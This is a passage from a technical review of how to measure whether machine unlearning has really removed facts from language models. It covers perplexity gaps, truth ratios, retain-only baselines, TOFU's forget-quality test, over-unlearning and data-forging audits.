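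This disturbance sets no target for the true answer or the false ones. If it destroys the information that later layers use to choose between them, the model can rely only on general plausibility, and the perplexity gap should shrink. But if some of that information gets through, the model can still favour the true answer.

Results vary accordingly. In tests by Li and colleagues, RMU cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64% to 29% and on its cyber security questions from 45% to 27%. Guessing would give 25% on either set. On TOFU, they used a combined score that includes the truth ratio and rises as the model retains less. With a one-billion-parameter model and 20 authors to forget, RMU scored 0.59, about the same as retraining. With a three-billion-parameter model and two authors to forget, RMU scored only 0.15, compared with 0.54 for retraining and 0.01 for the original model.

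Zhang, Qian and colleagues studied what unlearning disrupts by removing the words of a question one at a time and measuring how much each removal lowered the log-probability of the model's answer. They did this before and after unlearning with six methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. On questions about news articles, the unlearned models still relied on the same keywords in 70% of the cases they answered correctly, but in only 35% of the cases they now got wrong. The researchers conclude that unlearning mostly breaks the connection between keywords and answers, and that the knowledge often remains. However, the figure for wrong answers may be lower partly because a different answer would depend on different words.

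### When outputs and likelihoods disagree

In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (June 2026), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues reported a case in which a model's outputs got worse while the true answers became more likely. They took a small mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check, and applied gradient ascent to all its weights to remove its skill at three kinds of problem. The number of problems it solved fell from 45 to 22 out of 150.

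The model became worse at producing the reasoning for the same problems, but it gave the correct final answers more probability. The average log-probability per token fell by 0.143 for the worked solutions and rose by 0.975 for the final answers, so each token of a final answer was, on average, about 2.7 times as likely as before.

Zhou and colleagues did not score any false answers, so this result is not a perplexity gap. The model may simply have become more likely to give a short final answer of any kind. On 200 problems where it was supposed to keep its ability, it solved 56 instead of 77, so some of the lost performance was general damage. A gentler version of the unlearning, which updated only selected parts of the model, did almost no such damage. It reduced the number of targeted problems solved from 45 to 37 and raised the log-probability of the final answers by 0.078. In all eight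 cases that went from right to wrong, the worked solution became less likely but the final answer did not.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used gradient ascent on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The overlap between its written answers and the correct ones fell from 0.61 to 0.22, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 62% to 53%. A multiple-choice test doesn't require the model to produce the right sentence, so it can detect a preference for the true answer that doesn't show up in the model's writing.

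Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan tested whether unlearning removes a fact or only changes the answers to the questions used to remove it, in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (August 2026). They wrote two sets of questions about the same scientific claims and used gradient difference to unlearn one set at a time. Across six runs, the average loss on the true answers rose by 2.9 to 7.8 for the questions used in unlearning, but by only 0.15 to 0.93 for the other set. In one experiment on computer science claims, exact-match accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used in unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the other set.

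They also asked ten multiple-choice questions, each with its four options in all 24 possible orders, which made 240 items. Accuracy fell from 94.6% before unlearning to 47.5% afterwards, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The reordering shows that the model was not simply favouring one position in the list, but the 240 items still test only ten questions. A model that knew three of the answers and guessed the other seven would also average 47.5%. The 25% baseline may also be too low, because Paul and colleagues acknowledge that a model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question using general reasoning or surface cues.

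## How large a gap would a model show if it had never seen the data?

A model can assign lower perplexity to the true answer than to false ones without having learned the fact, so zero is the wrong baseline for the perplexity gap. For the same reason, 25% can be the wrong baseline for a four-option test.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that TOFU's retain-only model revealed details of answers it was not trained on in 23.75% of its replies to the 400 questions in the benchmark's largest forget set. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on all the authors, did so in 98.25% of its replies. GPT-4o judged each reply and was told to count only details that nobody could infer from the question alone.

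Published truth ratios seem to agree, but they are weaker evidence. For retain-only versions of Llama-2-7B, *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports an average of 0.67 on the forget set, and *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports 0.62 to 0.66. If these are averages of the plain ratio R, they correspond to gaps of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 in favour of the truth. But *GROM* (2026), a paper on a fast unlearning method, explains that its evaluation software averages the two-sided version, the smaller of R and 1/R, on the forget set. That average cannot exceed 1, even for a model with no overall preference for the truth. A score below 1 therefore does not show that a retain-only model favours the truth unless the paper makes clear that the score is an average of plain R.

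### Innocent reasons to prefer the truth

Some true answers are more plausible than the false alternatives, even to a model that has never seen the data. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to invent professors for DUSK, an unlearning benchmark, and with their first prompts nearly 40% of the graduation years were 2010. Suppose a professor in the forget set graduated in 2010 and the false alternative is 1987. A model trained only on the other professors would learn that 2010 is common and favour it for a professor it had never encountered. Jeung and colleagues revised their prompts over four rounds to spread such values more evenly.

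Common wording has a similar effect. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English should assign a lower perplexity to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. For a question about an illness, the true answer "a stroke" may have a lower perplexity than the false answer "a myocardial infarction", although strokes and heart attacks are both common.

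The question may contain a clue to the answer. One TOFU question asks what inspiration the author Elvin Mammadov drew from his home city, Baku. The answer in the training data mentions the city's rich culture, history and bustling life. The retain-only model, which was not trained on this author, replied that Baku's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere appear in his works. Names give clues too, because Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to choose each author's name to suit the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, and to put the full name in the questions. The name Elvin Mammadov, for example, could lead a model to rate Azerbaijan as a more likely birthplace than Peru.

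*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that many TOFU questions need only a yes or no, so a model has a 50% chance of being right whatever it has forgotten. If most of the true answers are "yes", a general tendency to agree would also produce a positive average gap. The paper's own dataset contains open questions about obscure historical topics, with specific dates, names or places as answers. These are hard to guess, but a model could still assign lower perplexity to the true date than to a particular false one.

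The false alternatives can also create a gap in a model that never saw the data. GPT-4 wrote the ones in TOFU. If it had changed "the bustling life of Baku" to "the silent glaciers of Baku", almost any model would prefer the original. People also write false alternatives that are easy to tell from the true answer. On the biology questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, always choosing the longest of the four answers gives 46% accuracy, according to *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

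When the truth is unusual, all of these causes can make a false answer more likely than the true one. If Mammadov wrote only in Icelandic, a retain-only model would probably assign lower perplexity to a false answer naming Azerbaijani, and its gap would be negative. An unlearned model with a gap of zero on that question would still retain some of the information it was meant to forget.

### Inference from facts the model was meant to keep

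A model may also infer a forgotten fact from related ones. If unlearning removes the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, the model may still retain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested how often related facts allow such inferences.

The researchers represented a model's knowledge as a graph, with people, places and other entities as points and facts as the links between them. The candidate facts came from YAGO3-10, a public database of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. For each fact, they asked the model to answer yes, no or unknown, and adjusted the probabilities of the three replies to match the model's actual accuracy. They computed the entropy of the replies, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one of them. They added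 a fact to the graph only if the model answered yes with an entropy of at most 1 bit.

Wei and colleagues chose 200 facts to which each model assigned high confidence and tried to remove them. For each fact, they collected the chains of up to three related facts that connected its subject to its object. They gave these chains, with confidence scores, to a stronger model, o4-mini, and told it to use only this material to rate from 0 to 5 how firmly the chains supported the target fact. In a check on 50 targets, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

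Their effectiveness score is the average proportional fall in this rating after unlearning. A score of 1 means the judge could no longer infer any of the targets, and 0 means no change on average. They computed the score once from the target fact alone and once with the related facts included. They tested 40 settings, covering two models, five unlearning methods and several ways of training. Adding the related facts lowered the score in all 40, and by more than 30% in over half. For example, one version of negative preference optimisation on a Llama model scored 0.69 on the target facts alone and 0.59 with the related facts. Another version, trained on plain sentences instead of questions, fell from 0.18 to 0.01.

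One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of this fact from 0.25 to 1.13, past the threshold, so a direct test would have counted it as forgotten. The model still answered confidently that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two facts. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since a firm known for its work with a company may not have designed every building the company owns.

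Because o4-mini did the reasoning, these results show what a capable reader could infer from the facts a model retains. They do not show that the model itself would make the inference or have a positive perplexity gap. There was also no retain-only model for comparison, since the models learned the facts during their original training on huge collections of text.

Researchers disagree about whether inference of this kind means that unlearning has failed. Wei and colleagues hold that it does, and *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* likewise aims to keep the target information out of replies even where a retain-only model would reveal it. Jeung and colleagues argue that the model should keep facts that also appear in the retain set. For example, if a newspaper has its report of an earthquake removed, the model should lose the report's wording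 but keep the facts that Wikipedia also gives. The stricter aim makes sense for someone who needs a secret kept, but it is a poor test of whether the forget set still influences the model, because a model trained without the forget set could make the same inferences.

### Residual knowledge as an excess

The way to separate what the forget set taught a model from what the model could have guessed is to subtract the retain-only model's gap:

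residual knowledge = gap of the unlearned model − gap of the retain-only model.

Both models must answer the same questions and score the same true and false answers. Suppose the average gaps are as follows.

| Model | Perplexity gap | Excess over the retain-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Unlearned | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Retain-only | 0.4 | 0 |

Training on the forget set accounts for 1.1 of the original model's gap of 1.5, and unlearning removed 0.9 of that. The remaining 0.2 is about 18% of what the forget set contributed. Measuring the gap from zero would make the unlearned model seem to retain 40% of the original preference for the truth (0.6 out of 1.5).

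In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) use the term "residual knowledge" in a similar way for image classifiers. They alter a forgotten image slightly and check whether the unlearned model still recognises it when a retrained model does not. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge.

An excess of 0.2 may be too small to mean anything, because retain-only models differ from one another. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore uses their whole distribution as the reference. An unlearned model with a gap of 0.6 would stand out if five retain-only models had gaps between 0.35 and 0.45, but not if their gaps ran from 0.1 to 0.7. TOFU instead uses a statistical test to compare the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of one retain-only model.

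The average can also hide a serious failure. An average excess of 0.2 over ten questions could mean a slight preference on each, or an excess of 2 on one question and none on the other nine. The second case is much worse for someone who asked a company to erase a home address.

The subtraction assumes that the two models would guess equally well. Unlearning can damage a model so badly that it no longer assigns higher probability to plausible answers than to implausible ones. Suppose this damage reduces the part of the gap that comes from guessing from 0.4 to 0.1, while 0.3 remains from the data the model was supposed to forget. The total gap is then 0.4, the same as the retain-only model's, so the excess is zero. An evaluator can check for this damage by comparing the two models on unrelated questions, to see whether the unlearned model's gaps are smaller there too.

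The retain-only model needs checking as well. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. In their main tests, the original models answered 95% to 100% of the forget-set questions correctly, and the retain-only models answered 77% to 82% correctly. Unlearning therefore had only about 20 percentage points of accuracy to remove. Khan and colleagues require a difference of at least 15 points before they test any unlearning method, because a smaller one would be hard to distinguish from sampling error on 100 questions.

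They also found that the MMBench benchmark repeats its questions with the options in a different order. Its 4,377 entries contain only 1,175 different questions, so a random split would put copies of about half the forget-set questions in the retain set. A "retain-only" model trained on that split would have seen many of the answers it was meant to be trained without. Its gap would be too large, so the excess measured against it would be too small.

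Khan and colleagues warn against treating this model as a perfect standard even when its training data is clean, because it depends on one training recipe and the retain set may contain information related to the forget set. Under the definition of residual knowledge used here, the baseline should include that related information.

### Random secrets

Most developers of large models cannot afford to train a retain-only model, so an evaluator may have to estimate its gap in some other way. The cleanest way is to test random secrets, like the one Carlini and colleagues planted, against false alternatives from the same random process. A model that never saw the secrets may show a positive gap for one and a negative gap for another, but its gaps will average zero over many secrets, so zero is the right baseline.

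This rules out every alternative cause described above, including inference from other facts. But someone has to plant the secrets before the original model is trained, so this can't be done for a model that already exists. The result also applies only to the secrets. A person's occupation may appear in many documents, in different words and alongside related facts, so a method that removes a random number may not remove the occupation.

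### Scoring answers without the question

If a model prefers the true answer even without the question, the preference comes at least partly from the answers themselves. *Deep Ignorance* used this check on WMDP's biology questions. Three language models given only the four options chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, about a third, and the researchers set those aside as too easy to guess.

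They also trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. These are close to retain-only models, although the filter may have missed some documents. The table gives their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Training data | All questions | Questions guessable from the options | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
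| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The unfiltered model seems to have about 28 percentage points of knowledge if the baseline is random guessing, but about 13 if the baseline is the strongly filtered model. Removing the guessable questions helped, but the filtered models still scored well above the 25% expected from random guessing on the rest.

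When the researchers instead scored each answer separately by its average log-probability per token, without listing the options, the filtered models performed close to chance. This gives some support to the perplexity gap, which also scores answers separately, because a model that cannot compare the options has fewer clues. But this test records only which answer scores highest, so it could miss a small average preference for the truth. The questions were also technical, and an author's genre or birthplace may be easier to guess.

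An evaluator could adapt the check by subtracting the gap computed without the question from the gap computed with it. This would remove much of the advantage of common words and natural phrasing, but not the effect of clues in the question, such as the mention of Baku, or of inference from retained facts. It could also remove evidence of real knowledge, because TOFU's answers often repeat the author's name. "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" can trigger whatever the model retains about Montenegro, even without the question. Replacing the name with "the author" would reduce this problem.

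Chen and colleagues made a similar correction for multiple-choice questions, where a model may prefer a certain option letter. They moved each answer through all four positions and subtracted the model's general preference for each letter. This removes the effect of position but not of what the answers say.

### Matched facts that the model never saw

When the data is invented, an evaluator can generate more of it and keep the extra out of training. Jeung and colleagues made 120 extra professors by the same process as the ones in their training data, and neither the original model nor the retain-only model ever saw them. Suppose the evaluator writes true and false answers about such people, and a model gives the "true" ones lower perplexity on average. That gap must come from something other than retained data, because training gave the model no information about which facts the evaluator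 labelled true.

Suppose an unlearned model has an average gap of 0.6 on the forgotten authors and 0.4 on matched authors it never saw. The difference of 0.2 estimates the same excess as a comparison with a retain-only model, but it is less distorted by general damage from unlearning, which affects both groups of authors. It would still be misleading if the damage were worse for the forgotten authors.

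Matching controls for plausibility, clues in names and the answer writers' habits, as long as these are equally strong in both groups. It does not control for facts that the forget set shares with the retain set. Half of the 120 professors in DUSK's training data appear in all five of its documents, so removing one document should still leave information about them in the model. Jeung and colleagues therefore do not expect a model to produce the same results for the forget set and the unseen professors, even after perfect unlearning. They compare the two groups using a different likelihood-based score and measure the result against a retain-only model.

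Good matches are also hard to find. Khan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell forget-set questions from unseen test questions by how confidently a model answered them. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect separation, it scored 0.19 for one retain-only model. That model had seen neither group, so the questions must have differed in some way other than memory, perhaps in difficulty or only by chance. Matching is harder still for real people, because an evaluator would need to find others who are equally obscure and know that the model had never read about them.

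### Several independently written false alternatives

GPT-4 wrote all five of TOFU's false answers, so they may share faults that averaging does not remove. It would be better to have several people or models each write a sentence for every genre on a list of possible genres, without knowing which one is true. If the gap stays about the same whichever writer's sentences the evaluator uses, one writer's style is unlikely to be the cause.

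Wei and colleagues took some of this care when they tested ways to question their models. For each of 37 relations, they wrote ten false facts with the right type of person or place in each position, and had people check that the facts were false. Using plausible alternatives keeps the true answer from standing out merely because the others are absurd.

No matter how many writers take part, the true answer may still be the most plausible one, and it may still be inferable from facts the model was meant to keep. An evaluator can check for inference by testing the unlearned model on related facts, as Wei and colleagues did. If the model retains enough of them to support the target, a positive gap could come from inference. Without a retain-only model, the evaluator cannot tell how much of the gap does.

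## What does it mean when the gap vanishes, reverses or matches a retrained model's?

If a retain-only model has an average perplexity gap of 0.4, an unlearned model with a gap of zero has overshot that target, and one with a negative gap has overshot it further. An unlearned model can match the average and still remember a few facts well, so TOFU's forget quality score compares the two models using the individual results for all the questions.

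### How forget quality works

The evaluator computes a truth ratio for every question in the forget set with both the unlearned model and the retain-only model. Forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors gives 40, 200 or 400 ratios per model.

The evaluator computes each model's cumulative distribution, which is the share of its ratios at or below any given value. Suppose 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.6, but only 45% of the retain-only model's are. The distributions differ by 0.25 at that value because the unlearned model clearly favours the truth on more of the questions.

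The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses D, the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of the two models' ratios. The p-value is the probability of getting a D at least this large if both models' ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues use this p-value as the forget quality, reading a low value as poor unlearning and a high one as strong forgetting.

The test uses the truth ratio instead of raw probabilities because two retain-only models trained with different random seeds may assign different probabilities to the same answer, although neither has seen it. The ratio cancels anything that raises or lowers the probabilities of the true and false answers by the same factor. A score based on word overlap was also rejected, because two replies can share equally few words with the true answer and still be very different from each other.

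The t-test and Wilcoxon test mainly compare averages or medians, so they could miss the difference between a retain-only model and one that strongly favoured the truth on half the questions and falsehoods on the other half. The two models could have the same average, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect the difference in spread.

However, the test compares the two sets of ratios without matching them by question. Suppose a retain-only model happens to predict an author's genre well and home address badly, while the unlearned model does the opposite because it retains the address. If the two models' ratios are the same two numbers in opposite order, D is zero and the p-value is 1.

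### Checks on models with known training

Maini and colleagues tried the test on models whose training data they knew. The table gives the three results as they describe them next to their plots.

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Phi, both trained on the retain set and tested on it | 0.9003 |
| One retain-only Llama, tested on the retain set and on the forget set | 1.097 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
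| Retain-only and original Llama, both tested on the forget set | 2.428 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The test found no difference between two models with the same training data, and a very clear one between models with and without the forget set. The labels are not entirely reliable, because the paper's appendix gives the same three numbers, rounded, for other comparisons. It lists 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the retain-only and original models on the forget set, and 2.43 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a retain-only model and one with random weights. The main conclusion holds either way, because both numbers are tiny.

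The appendix also compares retain-only models with each other on questions neither saw in training. The p-values range from 0.77 to 0.99, so the test produced no false positives there.

Before any TOFU training, Llama cannot remember anything about the invented authors, yet comparing it with a retain-only model gave p-values of 0.0031 with 400 questions, 0.0297 with 200 and 0.165 with 40. The first two fall below the usual 5% threshold, although Maini and colleagues describe the models as indistinguishable. This is probably because the retain-only model was trained on thousands of answers in TOFU's style and the other was not. A low p-value therefore shows that two models differ, but not that either remembers the forget set.

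### Why a high p-value does not prove a match

A p-value also depends on how many questions the evaluator asks. With n ratios from one model and m from the other, the test finds a significant difference at level α when

D > √(−ln(α/2) ÷ 2) × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m)).

At the 5% level, the first square root is about 1.36, so the threshold for D is about 0.30 with 40 questions per model, 0.14 with 200 and 0.10 with 400.

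Suppose an unlearned model behaves exactly like the retain-only model on 28 of 40 questions but retains the answers to the other 12 so well that their truth ratios are lower than any of the retain-only model's. D is then 12/40, or 0.30, which is just below the threshold of 0.304, so the model passes even though it retains almost a third of what it was supposed to forget. With 400 questions, a model could retain at most 38 answers in this way and still pass, which is less than a tenth.

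The TOFU results show how strongly the p-value depends on the number of questions. When Maini and colleagues compared the original model with retain-only models on the forget set, the p-value was 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ with 400 questions, 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 200 and 0.0005 with 40. These p-values imply that D was about 0.33, 0.41 and 0.45. The models were therefore furthest apart in the test with 40 questions, even though that test gave by far the weakest evidence of a difference. So it makes little sense to compare forget quality between forget sets of different sizes, or to say that a method with a score of 0.8 forgot more than one with a score of 0.4.

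The test also assumes independent samples, but both models answer the same questions. If a question makes the truth easy to guess, both models tend to have a low ratio on it. This usually makes the two distributions more alike than independent samples would be, so the test is easier to pass.

To show that two models match, an evaluator should first decide how large a difference would be acceptable, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Using too few questions makes an equivalence test like this harder for a model to pass, whereas it makes the forget quality test easier to pass.

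Most of the methods in the TOFU paper failed. When the task was to forget two authors, no method brought Llama's forget quality above 0.01, even though a test with 40 questions is statistically weak. Some models scored high when the task was to forget ten authors, but Maini and colleagues found that these models had lost much of their usefulness.

### When the gap is zero

A gap of zero can come from general damage to the model. One unlearned Llama model, asked what was next in Raven Marais's career, mentioned a successful series and then repeated the word "running". Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish can have the same truth ratios as a retain-only model, and so get a high forget quality. They therefore also report a score for the model's usefulness. This score is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on retained authors, real authors and general facts, so a single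 measurement near zero brings it close to zero.

A model that has learned nothing fails the test, however. A model with random weights should give true and false answers similar probabilities, so its truth ratio should be close to 1 on every question. In their appendix, Maini and colleagues report that such a model differed from a retain-only model on the forget set, with a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ on 400 questions, about as much as the original model did. They had expected it to resemble the retain-only model. A retain-only model makes guesses, some of them confident. If an unlearned model has a gap of zero on every question, then probably either it has lost the ability to guess or training has lowered the probability of the true answers to that of the false ones.

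### When the gap is negative

A negative gap can be a sign of over-unlearning. In the earlier example, the original model has an average gap of 1.5 and the retain-only model 0.4. If unlearning reduces the gap to −0.8, it goes from 1.1 above the retain-only model's gap to 1.2 below it. By this measure, the model is further from the retain-only model than it was before unlearning.

A reversed gap can also reveal the true answer. Suppose an evaluator asks 20 questions about an author and, for each one, ranks the true answer and five false ones by the likelihood the model assigns them. If the model had no relevant information and all six answers were equally plausible, the true answer would be the least likely on about one question in six, or three or four of the 20. If it is the least likely on 15, someone who knows that the model has undergone unlearning can guess most of the facts by choosing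 the least likely answer each time, but only if they already have a list of candidates that includes the true answer.

A negative gap, like a positive one, means little without a retain-only model for comparison. The comparison must also use the plain truth ratio, R, because the two-sided version, the smaller of R and 1/R, removes the gap's sign. If an evaluator ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the two-sided version, an unlearned model with a gap of −0.4 on every question would match a retain-only model with a gap of 0.4 on every question and get a forget quality of 1.

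Dorna and colleagues found strong signs of over-unlearning when they compared eight methods for making a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget 20 TOFU authors. Their forgetting score combines four measures of what the model retains, including a version of the truth ratio, and rises as the model retains less. Their privacy score uses membership inference attacks, which use a model's likelihoods to predict whether a text was in its training data. The score is high if the attacks give the same results on the unlearned model as on a retain-only model. The table shows some of the results. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference.

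| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Retain-only | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

Gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting, three times the retain-only model's score, but its privacy score was even lower than the original model's. The original model scores low on privacy because it assigns unusually high probability to the texts it was trained on, which distinguishes them from texts it never saw. Over-unlearning can also distinguish them, by making them unusually improbable. SimNPO's forgetting score almost exactly matched the retain-only model's, and its privacy score was the best of any method.

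Gradient difference can look like the best method or the worst, depending on whether the evaluator penalises overshooting. It ranked last of the eight methods when Dorna and colleagues combined all three scores, but first when they left out privacy, ahead even of the retain-only model. Leaving out privacy also moved SimNPO from first to sixth.

The method may not always overshoot this badly. Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings for each method and picked the best by forgetting and usefulness alone, because a developer would not normally have the retain-only model needed for the privacy score. That choice favours settings that forget too much. The privacy score of 0.003 shows that pushing a forgetting score as high as possible can take a model far from the behaviour it is supposed to imitate. It does not show that the perplexity gap was negative, because the attacks do not compare true answers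 with false ones.

How easily an outsider could exploit such traces depends on their access to the model. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues used gradient difference to make copies of Llama-2-7B forget one question each, then tried to pick out that question from five candidates. Methods based on the model's loss succeeded at most about 23% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With access to the weights, they could measure how strongly each question would push the weights to change, and they found the right one 99% of the time.

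That success depended partly on the set-up. The unlearning trained a small set of added weights, and the best attack compared the push on those weights with the push on the rest of the model. A simpler attack that used only the overall size of the push succeeded 35% to 41% of the time. The attacks used the questions without their true answers, so scoring the answers themselves might still reveal a reversed gap, despite the weak results for loss.

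### Matching on the forgotten examples but not near them

Even if an unlearned model matches a retain-only model on every item in the forget set, the two may differ on slightly altered versions. Hsu and colleagues, in their study of image classifiers, measure this difference with a ratio. They make noisy copies of a forgotten image, usually 100, and compare how often each model gives the right label:

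residual knowledge = P(unlearned model is right) ÷ P(retrained model is right).

A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recognises altered copies of the image more often than a model that never saw the image. A ratio below 1 suggests over-unlearning.

One method that Hsu and colleagues tested on a small set of images came close to the retrained model on the usual measures, mislabelling 7.0% of the forgotten images compared with the retrained model's 8.3%. Its ratio stayed above 1 even after they added noise. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, further training on the retain set alone left the ratio about as high as the original model's. Gradient ascent had the opposite problem, with a ratio below 1 even before they added noise. It mislabelled 61% of the forgotten images, compared with 9% for the retrained model.

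Hsu and colleagues also argue that some disagreement is inevitable unless the two models are exactly equivalent. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and in a space with so many dimensions, nearly every point is close to any large region where the models disagree. A slight change to an image therefore has some chance of making them disagree. The proof assumes that the models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, which may be true of random patterns of pixels but is a strong assumption for recognisable photographs.

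Their ratio can hide differences between models, as an average perplexity gap can. They write that it can equal 1 only if the two models are identical, but it would also equal 1 for two models that recognised the same number of noisy copies, even if they recognised different ones. Averaging over images can hide more differences, because ratios of 2 on one image and 0 on another also average to 1.

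They call a ratio below 1 "more tolerable" than one above 1, which seems to conflict with the low privacy scores that Dorna and colleagues give to over-unlearned models. The two groups have different risks in mind. Failing to recognise a face is the safer error when the concern is that a payment system will still recognise a customer who has left. But if someone is trying to find out whose data the company removed, an abnormally low score can be as revealing as a high one.

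Hsu and colleagues leave extending this to language models as an open problem, partly because it is less clear what counts as a small change to a text. Rewording a question is the obvious counterpart to adding noise, but a new wording can change how much the question reveals about the answer.

### What the finished model cannot prove

Even if an unlearned model matches a retain-only model on every test tried, an auditor may still want to know whether the developer removed the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the auditor cannot tell from the weights alone, because training with or without the data can produce the same weights.

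At each training step, a program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can produce almost the same average. In what Thudi and colleagues call forging, a developer who has to remove one example finds each batch in the training log that contained it and looks for a substitute batch that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. The rewritten log passes a check of every step and doesn't include the example, even though the developer hasn't altered the model.

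Large batches make forging easier. If the changes from single examples have a total variance of σ², the average over a batch of b examples has a variance of σ²/b. The probability that a batch's average lies further than ε from the overall mean is then at most

σ² ÷ (b × ε²).

As the batch size b grows, nearly all batches change the weights in nearly the same way, so a substitute is easy to find. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew random batches of 1,000 images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original step. The resulting weights were within about 10⁻⁶ of the real ones. When they drew from only a sixtieth of the data, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴.

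The proof shows that forgeable datasets exist for any error tolerance above zero, though it doesn't show that a developer could forge the removal of every example from every dataset. The existence of these datasets is enough to establish that particular weights, or a particular log, can't prove unlearning in general. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can only offer evidence of having run a suitable algorithm, and that outsiders must be able to check the computation.

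Later work disputes how practical forging is. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves for several kinds of model that the data points able to imitate a given training step are a vanishingly small part of all possible data. Under the paper's assumptions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the permitted error, d is the dimension of the data, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests on the logged batches. Dixit and colleagues also cite *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) for the finding that forged batches typically cause larger errors than ordinary randomness in computation does.

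Much of the disagreement is about how much error to tolerate. An auditor who can repeat each step more precisely than 10⁻⁶ would notice an error of that size, even though it may look negligible. Still, these objections help only an auditor who can see the training log and the data, because someone with just the finished model has no batches to test.

Auditors often lack the retain-only model too. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" for this reason. It instead proposes checking whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be removed. Under its assumptions, a model that meets this condition and remains useful will also be close to a retrained one.

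Maini and colleagues accept the result on forging but see no reason for it to prevent practical tests. A perplexity gap measures the model's current behaviour, while the forging result concerns what the developer did in the past. To forge the removal of the random nine-digit number that researchers planted in a small model's training data, a developer would need substitute batches that taught the model to prefer that number over a billion others. Ordinary text would almost never do that. If a model strongly favours many such secrets, an auditor has good evidence that they influenced it, whatever the log contains. If it shows no preference for them, the developer may have retrained it, unlearned the data successfully, or adjusted it just enough to pass the auditor's test.

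## How reliably does the gap separate models that learned the facts from models that did not?

The gap is useful to an auditor only if models that learned the facts have larger gaps than models that did not. Researchers can check this by training and scoring both kinds of model. In 2025, Dorna and colleagues did so for 12 metrics, including their version of the truth ratio, which rises as the model's preference for the true answer grows.

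### Sixty models with known training

The experiment used 60 copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. All 60 learned facts about 180 of the TOFU authors, but only 30 learned the true facts about the other 20. These 30 were trained on the facts in one of three forms: the original question-answer pairs, the same pairs with reworded answers, or long biographies. Of the other 30 models, ten had no extra training data, ten were trained on wrong answers to the questions about the 20 authors, and ten were trained on biographies of celebrities. This variety makes it harder for a metric to score well just by detecting a familiar format. The learning rate and length of training also varied.

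They call a metric's ability to tell the two groups apart its faithfulness and measure it by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means that every model with the facts scores above every model without them. With 30 models in each group, there are 900 pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 means that the model with the facts scores higher in about 855 of them.

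The truth ratio had an AUC of 0.95, the highest of the 12 metrics. Extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer a model can complete by itself, scored 0.92. The probability of the trained answer scored 0.82, and the overlap between the model's reply and that answer scored 0.79. The truth ratio's lead over extraction strength could be chance, because the sampling error of an AUC from so few models is about 0.03, but its lead over plain probability is much larger.

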